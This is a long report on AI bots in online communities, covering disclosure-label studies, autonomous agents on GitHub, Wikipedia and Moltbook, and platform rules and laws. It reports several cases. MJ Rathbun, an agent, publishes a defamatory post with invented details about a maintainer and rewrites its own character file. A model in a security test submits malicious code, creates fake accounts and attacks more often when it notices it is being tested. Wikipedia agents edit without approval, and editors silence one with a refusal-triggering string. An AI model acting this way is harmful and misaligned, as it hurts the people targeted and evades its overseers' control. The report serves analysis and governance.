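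| Notice | Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying it as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus its aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

At least 98% of each group, including those who saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. But they had not known the chatbot's aim, and learning it halved the chatbot's effect and turned people against the campaign behind the chatbot. This fits the results of Botivist, where a plain request from a declared bot did better than requests that added a persuasive appeal.

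Disclosing a chatbot's tendencies doesn't always reduce its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices on a chatbot that flatters its users. A plain AI label did not change participants' perceptions. A warning about the flattery lowered their trust in the chatbot, but they remained about as open to its advice.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their result doesn't cover feeds, where people may not know who wrote what. There a label gives readers new information, and they react to it, within limits. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found in a representative sample of British adults that an AI label made a text about a policy seem less accurate and less interesting, but had no significant effect on support for the policy.

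The effect of a label also depends on what readers assume about the rest of the page. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Readers trusted the supposedly AI-written profiles less only if they believed the set mixed human and AI profiles. Researchers call this the Replicant Effect. A forum with a few bots also mixes human and AI writing, so a label probably reduces trust in a bot more there than in a chatbot's own window.

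### Messages that depend on who sent them

The idea that people judge humans by their intentions fits best where members want more than information. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI. A program then randomly assigned each of them a person or an AI, told them which, and gave them five minutes to talk. The AI got better ratings than the human listeners only from people who had preferred an AI.

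Someone who posts in a support group has usually chosen to hear from people, if only by going there. A labelled bot that answers would therefore be at a disadvantage, even if its message is as good as a member's. One reason, according to *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI tool that helps volunteers write supportive replies, is that a person's supportive reply also shows that somebody read the post and chose to spend time on it. Participants rated the replies they wrote with the tool highly for empathy and connection, but there was concern that AI help would disrupt trust across the community.

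However, Shi and colleagues found that people who talked to an AI became more willing to choose one again, even if they had wanted a person. In the 2019 game, by contrast, 50 rounds with a cooperative bot did not change people's minds.

The award experiment supports only part of this explanation. People thanked the apparent person more for praise than for a lottery win, as they would if they were responding to an intention. Oda and colleagues also predicted that a bot would have more influence when it gave a reason suited to a machine, such as logic or a random draw, but the random draw was the bot's least successful reason.

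### Admitting it or being found out

Experiments on trust mostly concern people who use AI, because bots have no reputation to lose except the one their operators give them. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, which found that people trust someone less for disclosing that they used AI, whether the disclosure is voluntary or compulsory. Gentler wording, such as a note that AI had only proofread the text, did not prevent the loss of trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People seem to lose trust because the work looks less legitimate. In a separate study summarised in *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not its writer was labelled as using AI, but they thought a writer with that label was less qualified and had made less effort.

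Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use, which supports the idea that people resent late discovery. This makes disclosure an awkward choice, because members who declare their AI help are certain to lose some trust, while those who keep quiet lose more but only if someone catches them.

The timing of disclosure may matter less than it seems, however. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent that was secretly trying to manipulate them. Some saw warnings during the conversation, and the rest learned the truth only at the end. Those who learned late lowered their ratings of the agent's advice more sharply on three of five measures, but their ratings had started higher and still ended above those of the people who had been warned. The agent hid its aim, not the fact that it was an AI, so this is indirect evidence about hidden bots. The anger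 on r/changemyview is more direct evidence, but there is no version of that experiment with declared bots to compare it with.

### Where the label goes and who notices it

Bots have several ways to declare themselves, and members come across them at different moments.

| Form | Example | When a member sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Username | The word "bot" in the name, as Reddit's informal etiquette recommends | Next to every post |
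| Statement in the message | "I'm a bot, beep boop" | While reading the message |
| Profile note | "My directive is to give awards to Redditors" | Only on opening the profile |
| Platform label | Reddit's "[App]" | Next to the name, and on the profile |
| General notice | A consent form that mentions AI | Once, before joining |

The award bot used the first three together, so the experiment can't show which of them people noticed. The difference in thanks suggests that many noticed at least one.

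A general notice is the weakest of these because it doesn't tell members which account is the bot. Chakraborty and colleagues relied on one in their Thanksgiving discussions. Afterwards, 66% of participants in threads with generic agents, 64% in threads with persona agents, and 61% in threads with no AI thought that somebody had been an AI.

Asking people whether they saw a label can overstate how many noticed it. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 97.8% of people shown the label remembered seeing one, but so did 29.5% of people shown no label. False memories barely affect the first figure because the label was hard to miss, with a card before the chat and a banner during it. They would matter more for a fainter label: if half the people shown it reported seeing it, and 29.5% of those who missed it falsely remembered seeing it, only about 29% would have noticed it.

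Some labels are easy to miss because of where they appear. TikTok lets creators disclose AI images in a hashtag or description, and *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) notes that viewers may have to expand the text to see it. *Signals of Provenance* (2025) found that sighted people liked a single-line label for its simplicity, but none of the blind or low-vision participants interacted with one, partly because the page layout made it hard to reach with a screen reader. A statement in the message itself avoids this problem because anyone who reads the message will also read the statement.

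*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that a detailed account of how a newsroom had used AI lowered readers' trust, though not every disclosure did. Even so, about two thirds of participants preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to see more. BabyBot's hosts had already found a workable way to offer both, with a notice in the chat and a link to a page about the bot.

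Reddit put its label for bots next to the account name. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, announced the label under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Developers register their bots to receive it. A label doesn't give a bot any standing, however. For *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers ran openly labelled bots on Reddit and still had to build up the bots' karma, the site's score for how others have received an account's contributions, by posting in forums about video games.

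In experiments on content rather than accounts, people found items without a warning more credible when other items carried one, even after an explanation of how the labelling worked. If the same applies to accounts, operators who register their bots on Reddit may be making the unregistered ones more convincing.

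## AI agents that run their own accounts in open-source projects, Wikipedia and Moltbook

The operator of an AI agent may not know what the agent is doing, although Reddit's request that developers register their bots assumes that somebody does. The agent has its own account, keeps notes between sessions, runs on a schedule and chooses what to post. Its operator may not look at the results until days later, if at all.

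Many more of these agents appeared in early 2026 with the release of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026) credits it to a single developer, Peter Steinberger. It runs on LLMs from many sources, including downloadable ones, so no one company can switch off all the copies.

### From waking to posting

Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces a description by the anonymous operator of an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun. The operator had set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and had told it to create its own timed reminders for almost everything. Each time a reminder went off, the agent would have gone through a cycle roughly like this:

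1. *Wake.* The timer starts the program. The LLM remembers nothing of earlier sessions, so the program loads the agent's notes and a file named SOUL.md, which describes its character.
2. *Read.* The agent checks GitHub for comments that mention it and looks for projects with bugs. On a forum it would read the latest posts.
3. *Choose.* The LLM takes in all of this and picks an action, such as answering a comment or starting work on a bug.
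4. *Act.* The agent types commands that post the comment, submit the code or publish a page on its blog.
5. *Take notes.* The agent updates its files for next time. It can also edit SOUL.md, and so change its own character.

BabyBot also ran on a timer, but its makers had written every activity it could start. An agent can do anything its account allows, or choose to do nothing. If it wakes every half hour, an operator who checks on it each evening will find 48 choices already made.

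### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which changes go into Matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python with about 130 million downloads a month. On 10 February 2026, according to NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected*, the AI agent MJ Rathbun submitted a change that seemed to make one operation about 36% faster.

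The task came from a list that the project keeps for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from doing it. Matplotlib also required any new code to have a person behind it who could show that they understood it. Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent, according to its website, so Shambaugh closed the submission.

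The agent replied with a link to a new post on its blog, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In about 1,100 words, it accused Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent had gone through his past contributions and found that he had submitted speed improvements too. Mossdorf, in *WTF*, quotes its complaint that his 25% improvement was welcome and its 36% improvement was not. The agent had also searched the web for personal information about him, and Shambaugh writes that it presented invented details as fact. In the post, it ignored the fact that the task had been kept open to teach somebody.

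In the project's discussion, Shambaugh answered the agent patiently and at length. He wrote that whoever had deployed it was responsible for its conduct. He said such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he held off to see how the situation developed. He also asked agents not to lobby the maintainers about their AI policy. He later explained that he had written the reply mostly for other agents that might read the page. The maintainers eventually locked the thread.

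The next day the agent published a "truce" post in which it admitted that it had "crossed a line" and promised to read project guidelines more carefully. It left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh estimates, without having counted, that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet took the agent's side, usually where somebody had linked straight to its blog. This suggests that the post persuaded people who read only the agent's version. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and too dependent on the particular machine to accept from anyone. A reader of Shambaugh's blog remarked that a person who had done the same work would also have been annoyed. Another replied that a person would at least have learned something from the feedback.

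Within a few days, the technology news site Ars Technica covered the dispute in an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated them and retracted the article.

### How much did the operator do?

Shambaugh used GitHub's records to reconstruct the agent's activity. It had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that a program was running the account, but weaker evidence that nobody prompted the attack, because the operator could have sent a message at any point.

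The operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack and called the project a "social experiment". By this account, the operator had told the agent to blog often instead of sending progress reports. When the agent passed on a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and responded to the complaints only by telling the agent "you should act more professional". The agent had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.

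The operator also shared SOUL.md, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, champion free speech, and not let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". It also told the agent not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get an AI past its safeguards.

He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it all while pretending to be an AI. In the first case, the operator may have written a combative file and then neglected the agent, or the agent may have made the file more combative through its own edits. Some lines have spelling mistakes that look human, while others read like AI text. The operator couldn't say when the line "Don't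 stand down" had appeared, and mentioned that the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a forum for agents.

All of this rests on the operator's account, which can't be verified, and the operator has a reason to play down their part. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator then deleted the machines the agent had run on, and probably the best evidence with them. Even if the account is true, the operator had given the agent a blog, a character that pushes back and a standing order to answer critics by itself, which made an attack fairly likely without anyone ordering one.

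How often AI agents harass people is unknown. In November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias was still asking for examples of agents used for harassment. Matias (2026) expects both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

### What changed at Matplotlib

An older version of Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* asked contributors to be wary of posting AI output as comments and to make sure they understood any code that AI had helped them write. The current version forbids agents to open issues, submit code or comment. Maintainers close AI-generated submissions for beginners' tasks, and the form for proposing a change asks whether the contributor used AI. A rule requiring a human was already in force when Shambaugh closed the submission, so not all of these measures are a response to the attack.

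### A test in which a model put pressure on a maintainer

In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 went further than Rathbun during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute, which had given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards, reports that no harm resulted.

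Unlike Shambaugh, the institute could rerun the events. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often called such an attack harmful when asked about it separately. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real projects.

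Fake accounts are a more serious threat to a maintainer than an angry blog post. Rathbun was openly an AI, so Shambaugh could discount what it wrote. A maintainer who sees several apparent people asking for the same change doesn't have that reason to discount them.

### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

In early March 2026, Wikipedia's editors had to deal with an AI agent that edited under the name TomWikiAssist. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial modelling company, had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). The agent wrote new articles on subjects such as Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future, and Constitutional AI, a method of training AI systems.

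The account's user page stated that an AI agent operated it and took responsibility for checking its sources, so nobody needed detection software to find it. According to ForkLog, a volunteer known as SecretSpectre noticed the account after it had published several articles and asked about it, and the agent immediately confirmed it was an AI. SecretSpectre told other editors, and Ilyas Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account.

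The agent had been honest about being an AI, but this did not give it permission to edit. It had not gone through Wikipedia's approval process for bots, and Wikipedia's guideline at the time already banned AI from writing new articles from scratch. The block did not depend on the quality of the articles.

The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes a faster method that another editor had tried. The editor posted a string of characters that triggers a safety refusal in Claude models, and the agent then fell silent. The trick presumably works only on an agent that runs on Claude and reads the page. It may also affect bystanders. Some chatbots broke off when Shambaugh asked them to research his own case. He attributed this to their safety filters, but readers of his blog suggested that people had posted the same sort of string on Rathbun's pages.

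Less than a week later, the Wikipedia editor who had blocked the account asked on its talk page what the account had been for. Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages, and the agent answered the next day.

The agent also wrote about the block on its own blog. In a 12 March post quoted by Gizmodo, it accepted that it had been editing at scale without approval and called the block "Fair". But it complained about how editors had treated it, and ForkLog reports that it objected to their questioning whether it was "real enough" to choose its own subjects. Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* describes these posts as protests that a human operator directed, whereas Gizmodo treats them as the agent's own. Rathbun's case shows how both could be partly right, since an operator can tell an agent to blog about its work and let it choose the subject and tone.

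Wikipedia's editors later adopted a stricter guideline on AI text. Lebleu, who proposed it, was worried partly that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", as quoted in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The people who check an agent's edits are volunteers with limited time.

### Moltbook, a forum for agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a deliberate copy of Reddit on which only AI agents were supposed to post. According to *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026), an operator pointed an agent to a public file of registration instructions, then usually claimed the agent with a post on social media. The agent then visited on a schedule to post, comment, vote and follow others. Meta has since bought the site.

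On Moltbook, people worried about humans posing as bots, the reverse of the concern on most sites. 404 Media found a huge amount of clearly human activity presented as impressive AI behaviour. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that 54% of activity came from people masquerading as bots, though he could not tell whether those people typed the posts themselves or prompted agents to write them. Goyal and colleagues cite research that found only a minority of active agents to be genuinely autonomous. They could not separate autonomous from human-directed activity in their own data, so in any comparison with a human forum, Moltbook represents a mixture of agents and their operators.

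For *Do AI Agents Gossip?*, Hua, Lin and Hsieh (2026) collected more than 2.1 million posts from Moltbook's first seven weeks. In a random sample of 1,500, about 57% were automated posts for creating crypto tokens rather than conversation.

### A few agents wrote most of it

Goyal and colleagues compared five topics that had a forum on both Moltbook and Reddit: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and "offmychest", where people confess and vent. Their data cover the two weeks from 27 January 2026.

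| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 5,042 | 81,083 |
| Posts and comments | 73,899 | 189,838 |
| Most by a single account | 4,219 | 216 |
| Share written by the busiest 1% of accounts | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Inequality of activity (Gini coefficient) | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Accounts active in at least two of the five forums | 33.8% | 0.5% |

On Moltbook, about 50 accounts wrote nearly half of the text. The busiest averaged about 300 posts and comments a day, or one every five minutes around the clock, a rate that a program on a timer can sustain but a person cannot.

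The last row of the table probably exaggerates the difference. The five forums made up a much larger part of Moltbook, which was still new, than of Reddit, so an agent that moved between forums was more likely to appear in two of the five. But when Goyal and colleagues took an equally small sample of Reddit's accounts, only about 2.4% of the most active were in more than one forum.

Agents that post in many forums also make Moltbook's forums look alike, more than any uniform AI style does. When the researchers kept only the agents that stayed in one forum, the forums were at least as distinct from each other in topic as Reddit's.

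The agents used flatter language than Reddit users. Their posts had 44% fewer emotional words, 77% fewer angry words and 31% fewer words about social life. The gap was widest in offmychest, a forum for sharing personal troubles. In the consciousness forum, however, agents linked the subject's concepts much as people did. Goyal and colleagues also conclude that agents assert more and explore less, partly because their comments contained 34% fewer tentative words. That conclusion is doubtful on this evidence, because words expressing certainty were also 31% rarer.

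### Gossip among agents

Hua and colleagues compared gossip on Moltbook with gossip on six boards of PTT, a large Taiwanese bulletin board. They defined gossip as talk that evaluates someone who is not part of the conversation. They chose PTT over Reddit because Moltbook copies Reddit, so agents could resemble Reddit's users just by imitating the template. An LLM judged 1,500 random posts from each site.

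| Share of posts with gossip | PTT | Moltbook, all posts | Moltbook, without token posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Including gossip about human celebrities | 35.4% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Excluding it | 13.8% | 2.3% | 5.3% |

The paper's main finding, that gossip was 2.6 to 6 times rarer on Moltbook, comes from the bottom row, which excludes gossip about celebrities. With celebrities included, the gap is about 6 to 14 times. The comparison also depends on which boards are sampled. One PTT board about relationships accounts for 9% of the sample and 39% of the gossip in the bottom row. The basketball board has a rate of 1.4% in that row, below Moltbook's, because nearly all its gossip is about famous players.

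On Moltbook, 65% of the gossip was about other agents and 22% about the agent's own operator. When agents gossiped about each other, they presented 17% of it as something they had seen or heard themselves, compared with 49% when people on PTT gossiped about partners, friends or colleagues. Agents quoted a document, log or screenshot more often than people did. However, almost all of the PTT examples come from the relationship board, and people don't usually cite documents when they talk about a former partner.

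The clearest difference was in how often replies challenged the original judgement, which happened in 65% of PTT threads but only 21% of Moltbook threads. When an early reply agreed with the judgement, nobody challenged that agreement in 84% of agent threads and 45% of human ones. Hua and colleagues checked the LLM's labels against two human annotators, who often disagreed with it about whether a reply was a challenge. After they corrected for the LLM's errors, challenges were still 1.5 to 3.6 times as common in the human threads. The PTT posts span twenty years and are in Mandarin, so culture and language may explain part of the gap.

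Although Moltbook's agents agree with each other, newcomers do not seem to learn from regulars. Goyal and colleagues cite a study that found no observable socialisation among the agents, even after sustained interaction. This is some evidence against the suggestion that Rathbun picked up its combative lines on Moltbook, but a study of the whole population could easily miss one agent that rewrote its own file.

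## The rules communities, platforms and governments have made for bots

MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist both broke existing rules. Those rules gave volunteers grounds to close MJ Rathbun's code submission and block TomWikiAssist's account, but they did not keep either agent out. Most rules about bots have the same limit. They guide cooperative operators and give members a reason to remove a bot whose operator ignores them.

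### Subreddits and forums

Reddit's users wrote an informal code of manners for bots, the "Bottiquette". Oda and colleagues note that Reddit encourages developers to follow it but leaves enforcement largely to the people in each subreddit. A bot banned from one subreddit can therefore keep posting in others. Oda and colleagues think this local policing has led to a friendlier relationship between people and bots than on X or Facebook. The code recommends putting "bot" in a bot's name, which suits developers who want their bots to be recognised, such as the maker of haiku_robot, but not operators who hide theirs.

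Some subreddits also have rules about AI-generated text and pictures. Travis Lloyd and colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits and found in 2024 that few had rules about AI, although the number that did had more than doubled in a year. These rules were more common in large subreddits and in those about art or celebrities. They were less common in social support groups, which is odd, since a false claim of experience can do the most damage there. The count predates the AI agents of 2026, so the number is probably higher now.

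When somebody reports a post under such a rule, the moderators decide whether it broke the rule, and they can delete the post or ban its author. They often have little but the text to go on, and AskHistorians has banned real people by mistake. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, forbids comments written or edited by AI because it wants conversation between humans. Its moderators don't have to decide how much AI help is too much, but members who are unsure of their English can't use a chatbot to correct their comments.

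### A chat network that agents keep joining

Libera.Chat, an IRC network that many open-source projects use, sets out its rules on agents in *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026). A bot may not join a channel without permission from the people who run it. The network assumes that an LLM may at any time do whatever the software around it allows. Staff may ban software that tends to break these rules when badly configured.

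Libera.Chat's assumption about LLMs is unusual because it applies regardless of how a bot has behaved. Even if someone installs an OpenClaw agent in a gardening channel and tells it to stay there, the network assumes it might join other channels if it is able to. Those at the meeting reaffirmed that the network should ban agent software that can "wander", and mentioned agents that had already caused trouble for the people running them. Staff don't have to guess what a particular agent will do, but the rule also shuts out agents that would have behaved well.

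People kept installing such agents anyway. Some may not have known the rules, but several wrote to the network as if they thought their own software was exempt. The meeting decided against naming the banned programs, because LLM agents and their operators tend to treat anything missing from a list of examples as allowed. It chose instead to clarify the network's FAQ and review the policy in January 2027.

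Libera.Chat also expects to introduce "bot mode", which tags each message from a bot that has switched it on. Participants in the meeting quickly leaned towards requiring it for bots that post LLM text, but they could not decide whether to require it for all bots and put off that decision too. A strong recommendation would be unenforceable, and they disliked the idea of a requirement that they never meant to enforce strictly.

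### Open-source projects

Some projects refuse AI-written code. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, did so in 2024. Others try to separate good submissions from bad, which is difficult. OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-made map of the world, has been discussing "zero-effort" AI pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to its code. Norman (2026) remarked in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?* that a written policy helps only people willing to be helped, and that those who put in the least effort are unlikely to read it.

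Norman had meant to suggest stricter treatment of submissions that fail the project's automatic tests, but most AI submissions in the data pass them. Maintainers therefore still have to read the code, which is the work the project wanted to spare them.

Norman also distinguishes an AI policy, which is for people, from a file of instructions for agents. An agent might read such a file even if its operator never looks at the project, much as Shambaugh hoped other agents would read the reply to Rathbun. But an agent can ignore the file, and the maintainers would have no more control over the operator than before.

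### Wikipedia's approval process

The English Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, and its editors decide which ones may run. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, an operator goes through these steps:

1. *Account.* The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, and links it to their own.
2. *Request.* The operator posts a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast, with links to discussions in which editors supported the task.
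3. *Trial.* A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced editors, usually allows a short trial. The operator checks the bot's edits and repairs its mistakes, and anyone may comment.
4. *Decision.* The group approves or declines the task. The bot must be harmless and useful, and do only what editors have agreed they want. The group can settle simple or hopeless requests without a trial.
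5. *Flag.* A bureaucrat, an editor with the power to grant such rights, marks the account as a bot. The flag lifts some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes.
6. *Shut-off.* Many bots have a stop button on their page, which editors should try first. If there is none, or the matter is urgent, they ask an administrator to block the account.

The policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence. Someone who drives without a licence can get into trouble however well they drive, and having one doesn't give them the right to speed. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot on sight. Operators can appeal, and editors can ask the group to reconsider a bot it has approved. Approval lapses if both the bot and its operator are inactive for two years.

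Bots are scrutinized early because most people never see the edits they make later. A bot may normally make up to 20 edits a minute, or 28,800 a day. If one edit in a thousand were wrong, that would be about 29 mistakes a day. The policy therefore restricts tasks that need judgement. Unsupervised bots normally may not even correct spelling, because their programmers can't foresee every case in which an odd spelling is right. Bots that undo vandalism are an exception, because editors have agreed to accept a certain rate of errors.

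AI agents hardly fit this process. TomWikiAssist picked its own articles, so nobody could have described its task exactly in advance. An agent that chooses a new task each time it runs might need dozens of approvals a day. The policy also tells operators not to answer messages about a bot from the bot's own account, so that editors deal with a person, but TomWikiAssist answered such messages itself.

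The agent also caused trouble that the rules were not written to handle. The Wikipedian reports that it volunteered the full name of its alleged operator. Wikipedia forbids revealing an editor's identity, but nobody could say whether any person was responsible for the disclosure, or even whether the name was right. The agent then accused an editor of breaking the rules on civility and harassment, partly for trying to silence it with the string that triggers a refusal. In response, editors removed its access to its own talk page.

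Some editors argued that a rule on "bot-like editing" already covers agents. It applies to anyone who makes careless changes at high speed or in bulk, with or without software. Others replied that an agent can edit at a person's pace, as TomWikiAssist did. Later in March 2026 editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had not identified itself as one. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make an account appear to connect from somebody's home, but it was no harder to block than TomWikiAssist.

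### Wikipedia's rule on AI text

Wikipedia also regulates the text itself, whoever posts it. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) quotes an editor who said the mood had moved from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry". Reporters' Lab notes that many editors saw the old guideline, which covered only new articles, as a placeholder.

Wikipedia's new rule, adopted in March 2026, prohibits using LLMs to write or rewrite article content, with two exceptions, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may accept an LLM's basic corrections to their own writing if a person has checked them and the LLM has added no content of its own. They may also use LLMs to translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate guidance. Wikipedia also warned editors against witch-hunts.

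Since August 2025, Wikipedia editors have been able to nominate suspected AI articles for speedy deletion instead of waiting for the usual discussion. Typical signs are invented references and leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Filters check for suspicious text and, since September 2026, for citations that an AI may have supplied. Another tool warns people who paste in text containing hidden data from a chatbot. It should catch careless people, but it won't catch agents that send their edits directly to the site, because they don't paste text.

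In October 2026 Wikimedia reported that OpenAI's agents had taken unauthorised actions on its platforms, including editing wikis (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). An approval process can't screen a bot whose operator never applies, and an operator who doesn't know an agent is editing Wikipedia has no reason to.

In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Jimmy Wales says Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because it still makes things up, but that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss. Editors would decide what to do with each alert, so a mistake would take up some of their time but would not reach the article.

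### Bots that earn the right to write corrections

X gives bots a larger role in Community Notes, where they can write corrections alongside volunteers. In July 2025 it began a pilot that let developers connect AI note writers. A bot starts by submitting practice notes, and X admits it if those are good enough. X then shows the bot's notes publicly, like a person's, only if people who usually disagree with each other rate them helpful. Users can see that an AI wrote a bot's notes. Bots may not rate notes, and a bot can lose the right to write them if people find its notes unhelpful.

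Wikipedia approves a bot based on a description of its task and a short trial, while X keeps judging a bot by how people rate the Community Notes it writes. X's method suits an LLM better because nobody has to specify in advance what it will write. There is plenty of room for more note writers, since few of the posts that people asked Grok about had a note. But bots can write notes far faster than people can rate them, and raters faced with too many passable notes may miss the good ones or stop rating.

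### Depending on bots that outsiders made

Because most communities use bots built by outsiders, their rules also depend on what those bots can do. Hwang, Kiene and colleagues interviewed 16 people who ran or had run Discord servers for *Adopting Third-party Bots for Managing Online Communities* (2024), and six described themselves as having little technical experience. Someone who adopts another person's bot has to find out whether it does what the community needs, set it up, and work out what went wrong when it fails. Some bots also have features that only paying subscribers can use.

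AutoMod, the most common moderation bot on Reddit, shows how an outsider's bot can become part of a platform. Chad Birch, a Reddit moderator, wrote it, other moderators adopted it, and Reddit eventually made it an official feature. Moderators specify what it should catch using regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text and take some practice to write. If a gardening subreddit tried to keep out posts about drugs by removing any post containing "weed", it would also remove posts about garden weeds. Hwang and colleagues point out that moderators often lack the data to see how many innocent posts such a filter removes.

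The people Hwang and colleagues interviewed relied on others who ran servers to recommend bots and explain how to use them. This help filled many gaps in their knowledge and changed how they felt about the work. The team also noticed that leaders chose combinations of bots to make their servers distinctive, but the shared advice led them to think about bots in the same way. The study may overstate how much leaders rely on each other, because the team found some of its participants in servers where community leaders meet.

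A platform's decisions can also lead outside developers to shut down bots that moderators rely on. BotDefense, a volunteer project, banned spam bots from thousands of subreddits until 2023, when its makers closed it after Reddit restricted and began charging for access to its API. The moderators who used it had no say in either decision. Reddit's own automation avoids that risk but gives moderators less control.

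### Platform labels and proof of being human

Discord tags every account that a developer has registered as a bot. On Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, the owner of an account ticks a box to mark it as automated. The labels on Reddit and X also depend on the bot's operator. These labels help members recognise bots whose operators cooperate, but someone who runs an ordinary account with software can avoid them, at the risk of suspension.

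Reddit announced in March 2026 that it would ask accounts that behave suspiciously but aren't declared as bots to show that a person is behind them, and restrict those that can't. Reddit's software decides which accounts to ask, so it will sometimes flag real people, as any detector does. The check does less harm than a ban because a person who is wrongly flagged can pass it.

A light check that a person is present might use a passkey, which the person unlocks on their phone or computer, for instance with a fingerprint. This shows the site that somebody unlocked the device, but doesn't identify them. But a bot's operator can unlock the device, pass the check and let the bot keep posting. Limiting each person to one account would require stronger evidence, such as an eye scan or a government identity document, and a company would then handle, and might store, information that could identify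 people.

Identity checks burden some members more than others. A member of a gardening group may not mind showing a passport, but someone who has joined a forum about domestic violence or an illegal drug under an invented name may leave instead. The forum could then lose the members it most needs to hear from, while a determined bot operator pays someone to pass the check.

### California and the European Union

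Two laws on disclosure come closest to dealing with bots in communities. California's bot law forbids some deceptive uses of bots, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets a general disclosure duty for AI systems that talk with people.

| | California's bot law | EU AI Act, Article 50, first duty |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | July 2019 | August 2026 |
| What triggers it | Using a bot to mislead someone in California about its being a bot, in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence a vote | Supplying or putting into use an AI system meant to interact directly with people |
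| Whom it binds | The person who uses the bot | The provider, who develops the system or has it developed |
| How to comply | Disclose the bot clearly and conspicuously | Make sure people know by the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
| Maximum penalty | $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair competition law | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The California law is narrow. It could cover the fox8 accounts that promoted cryptocurrency, or a company that secretly recommends its own peptides on Reddit, if they reached Californians. It probably would not have covered the Zurich bots on r/changemyview, since they were not selling anything or seeking votes. Prosecutors would also have to find the operator and prove an intent to deceive, and both are difficult when the bot is hidden.

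California added a second law in January 2026 for companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Their operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and people harmed by a violation can sue. The law is aimed at consumer chatbot services, but it might conceivably also cover a forum bot that has a persona and remembers each regular.

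Article 50 applies much more broadly because it does not depend on motive. It would cover an LLM bot that poses as a member only to make conversation. But the act exempts systems developed and put into use solely for scientific research, so a repeat of the Zurich experiment might not be covered. Under a separate rule in the same article, people who use AI to publish text informing the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Activists who run LLM bots professionally would have to consider this rule as well.

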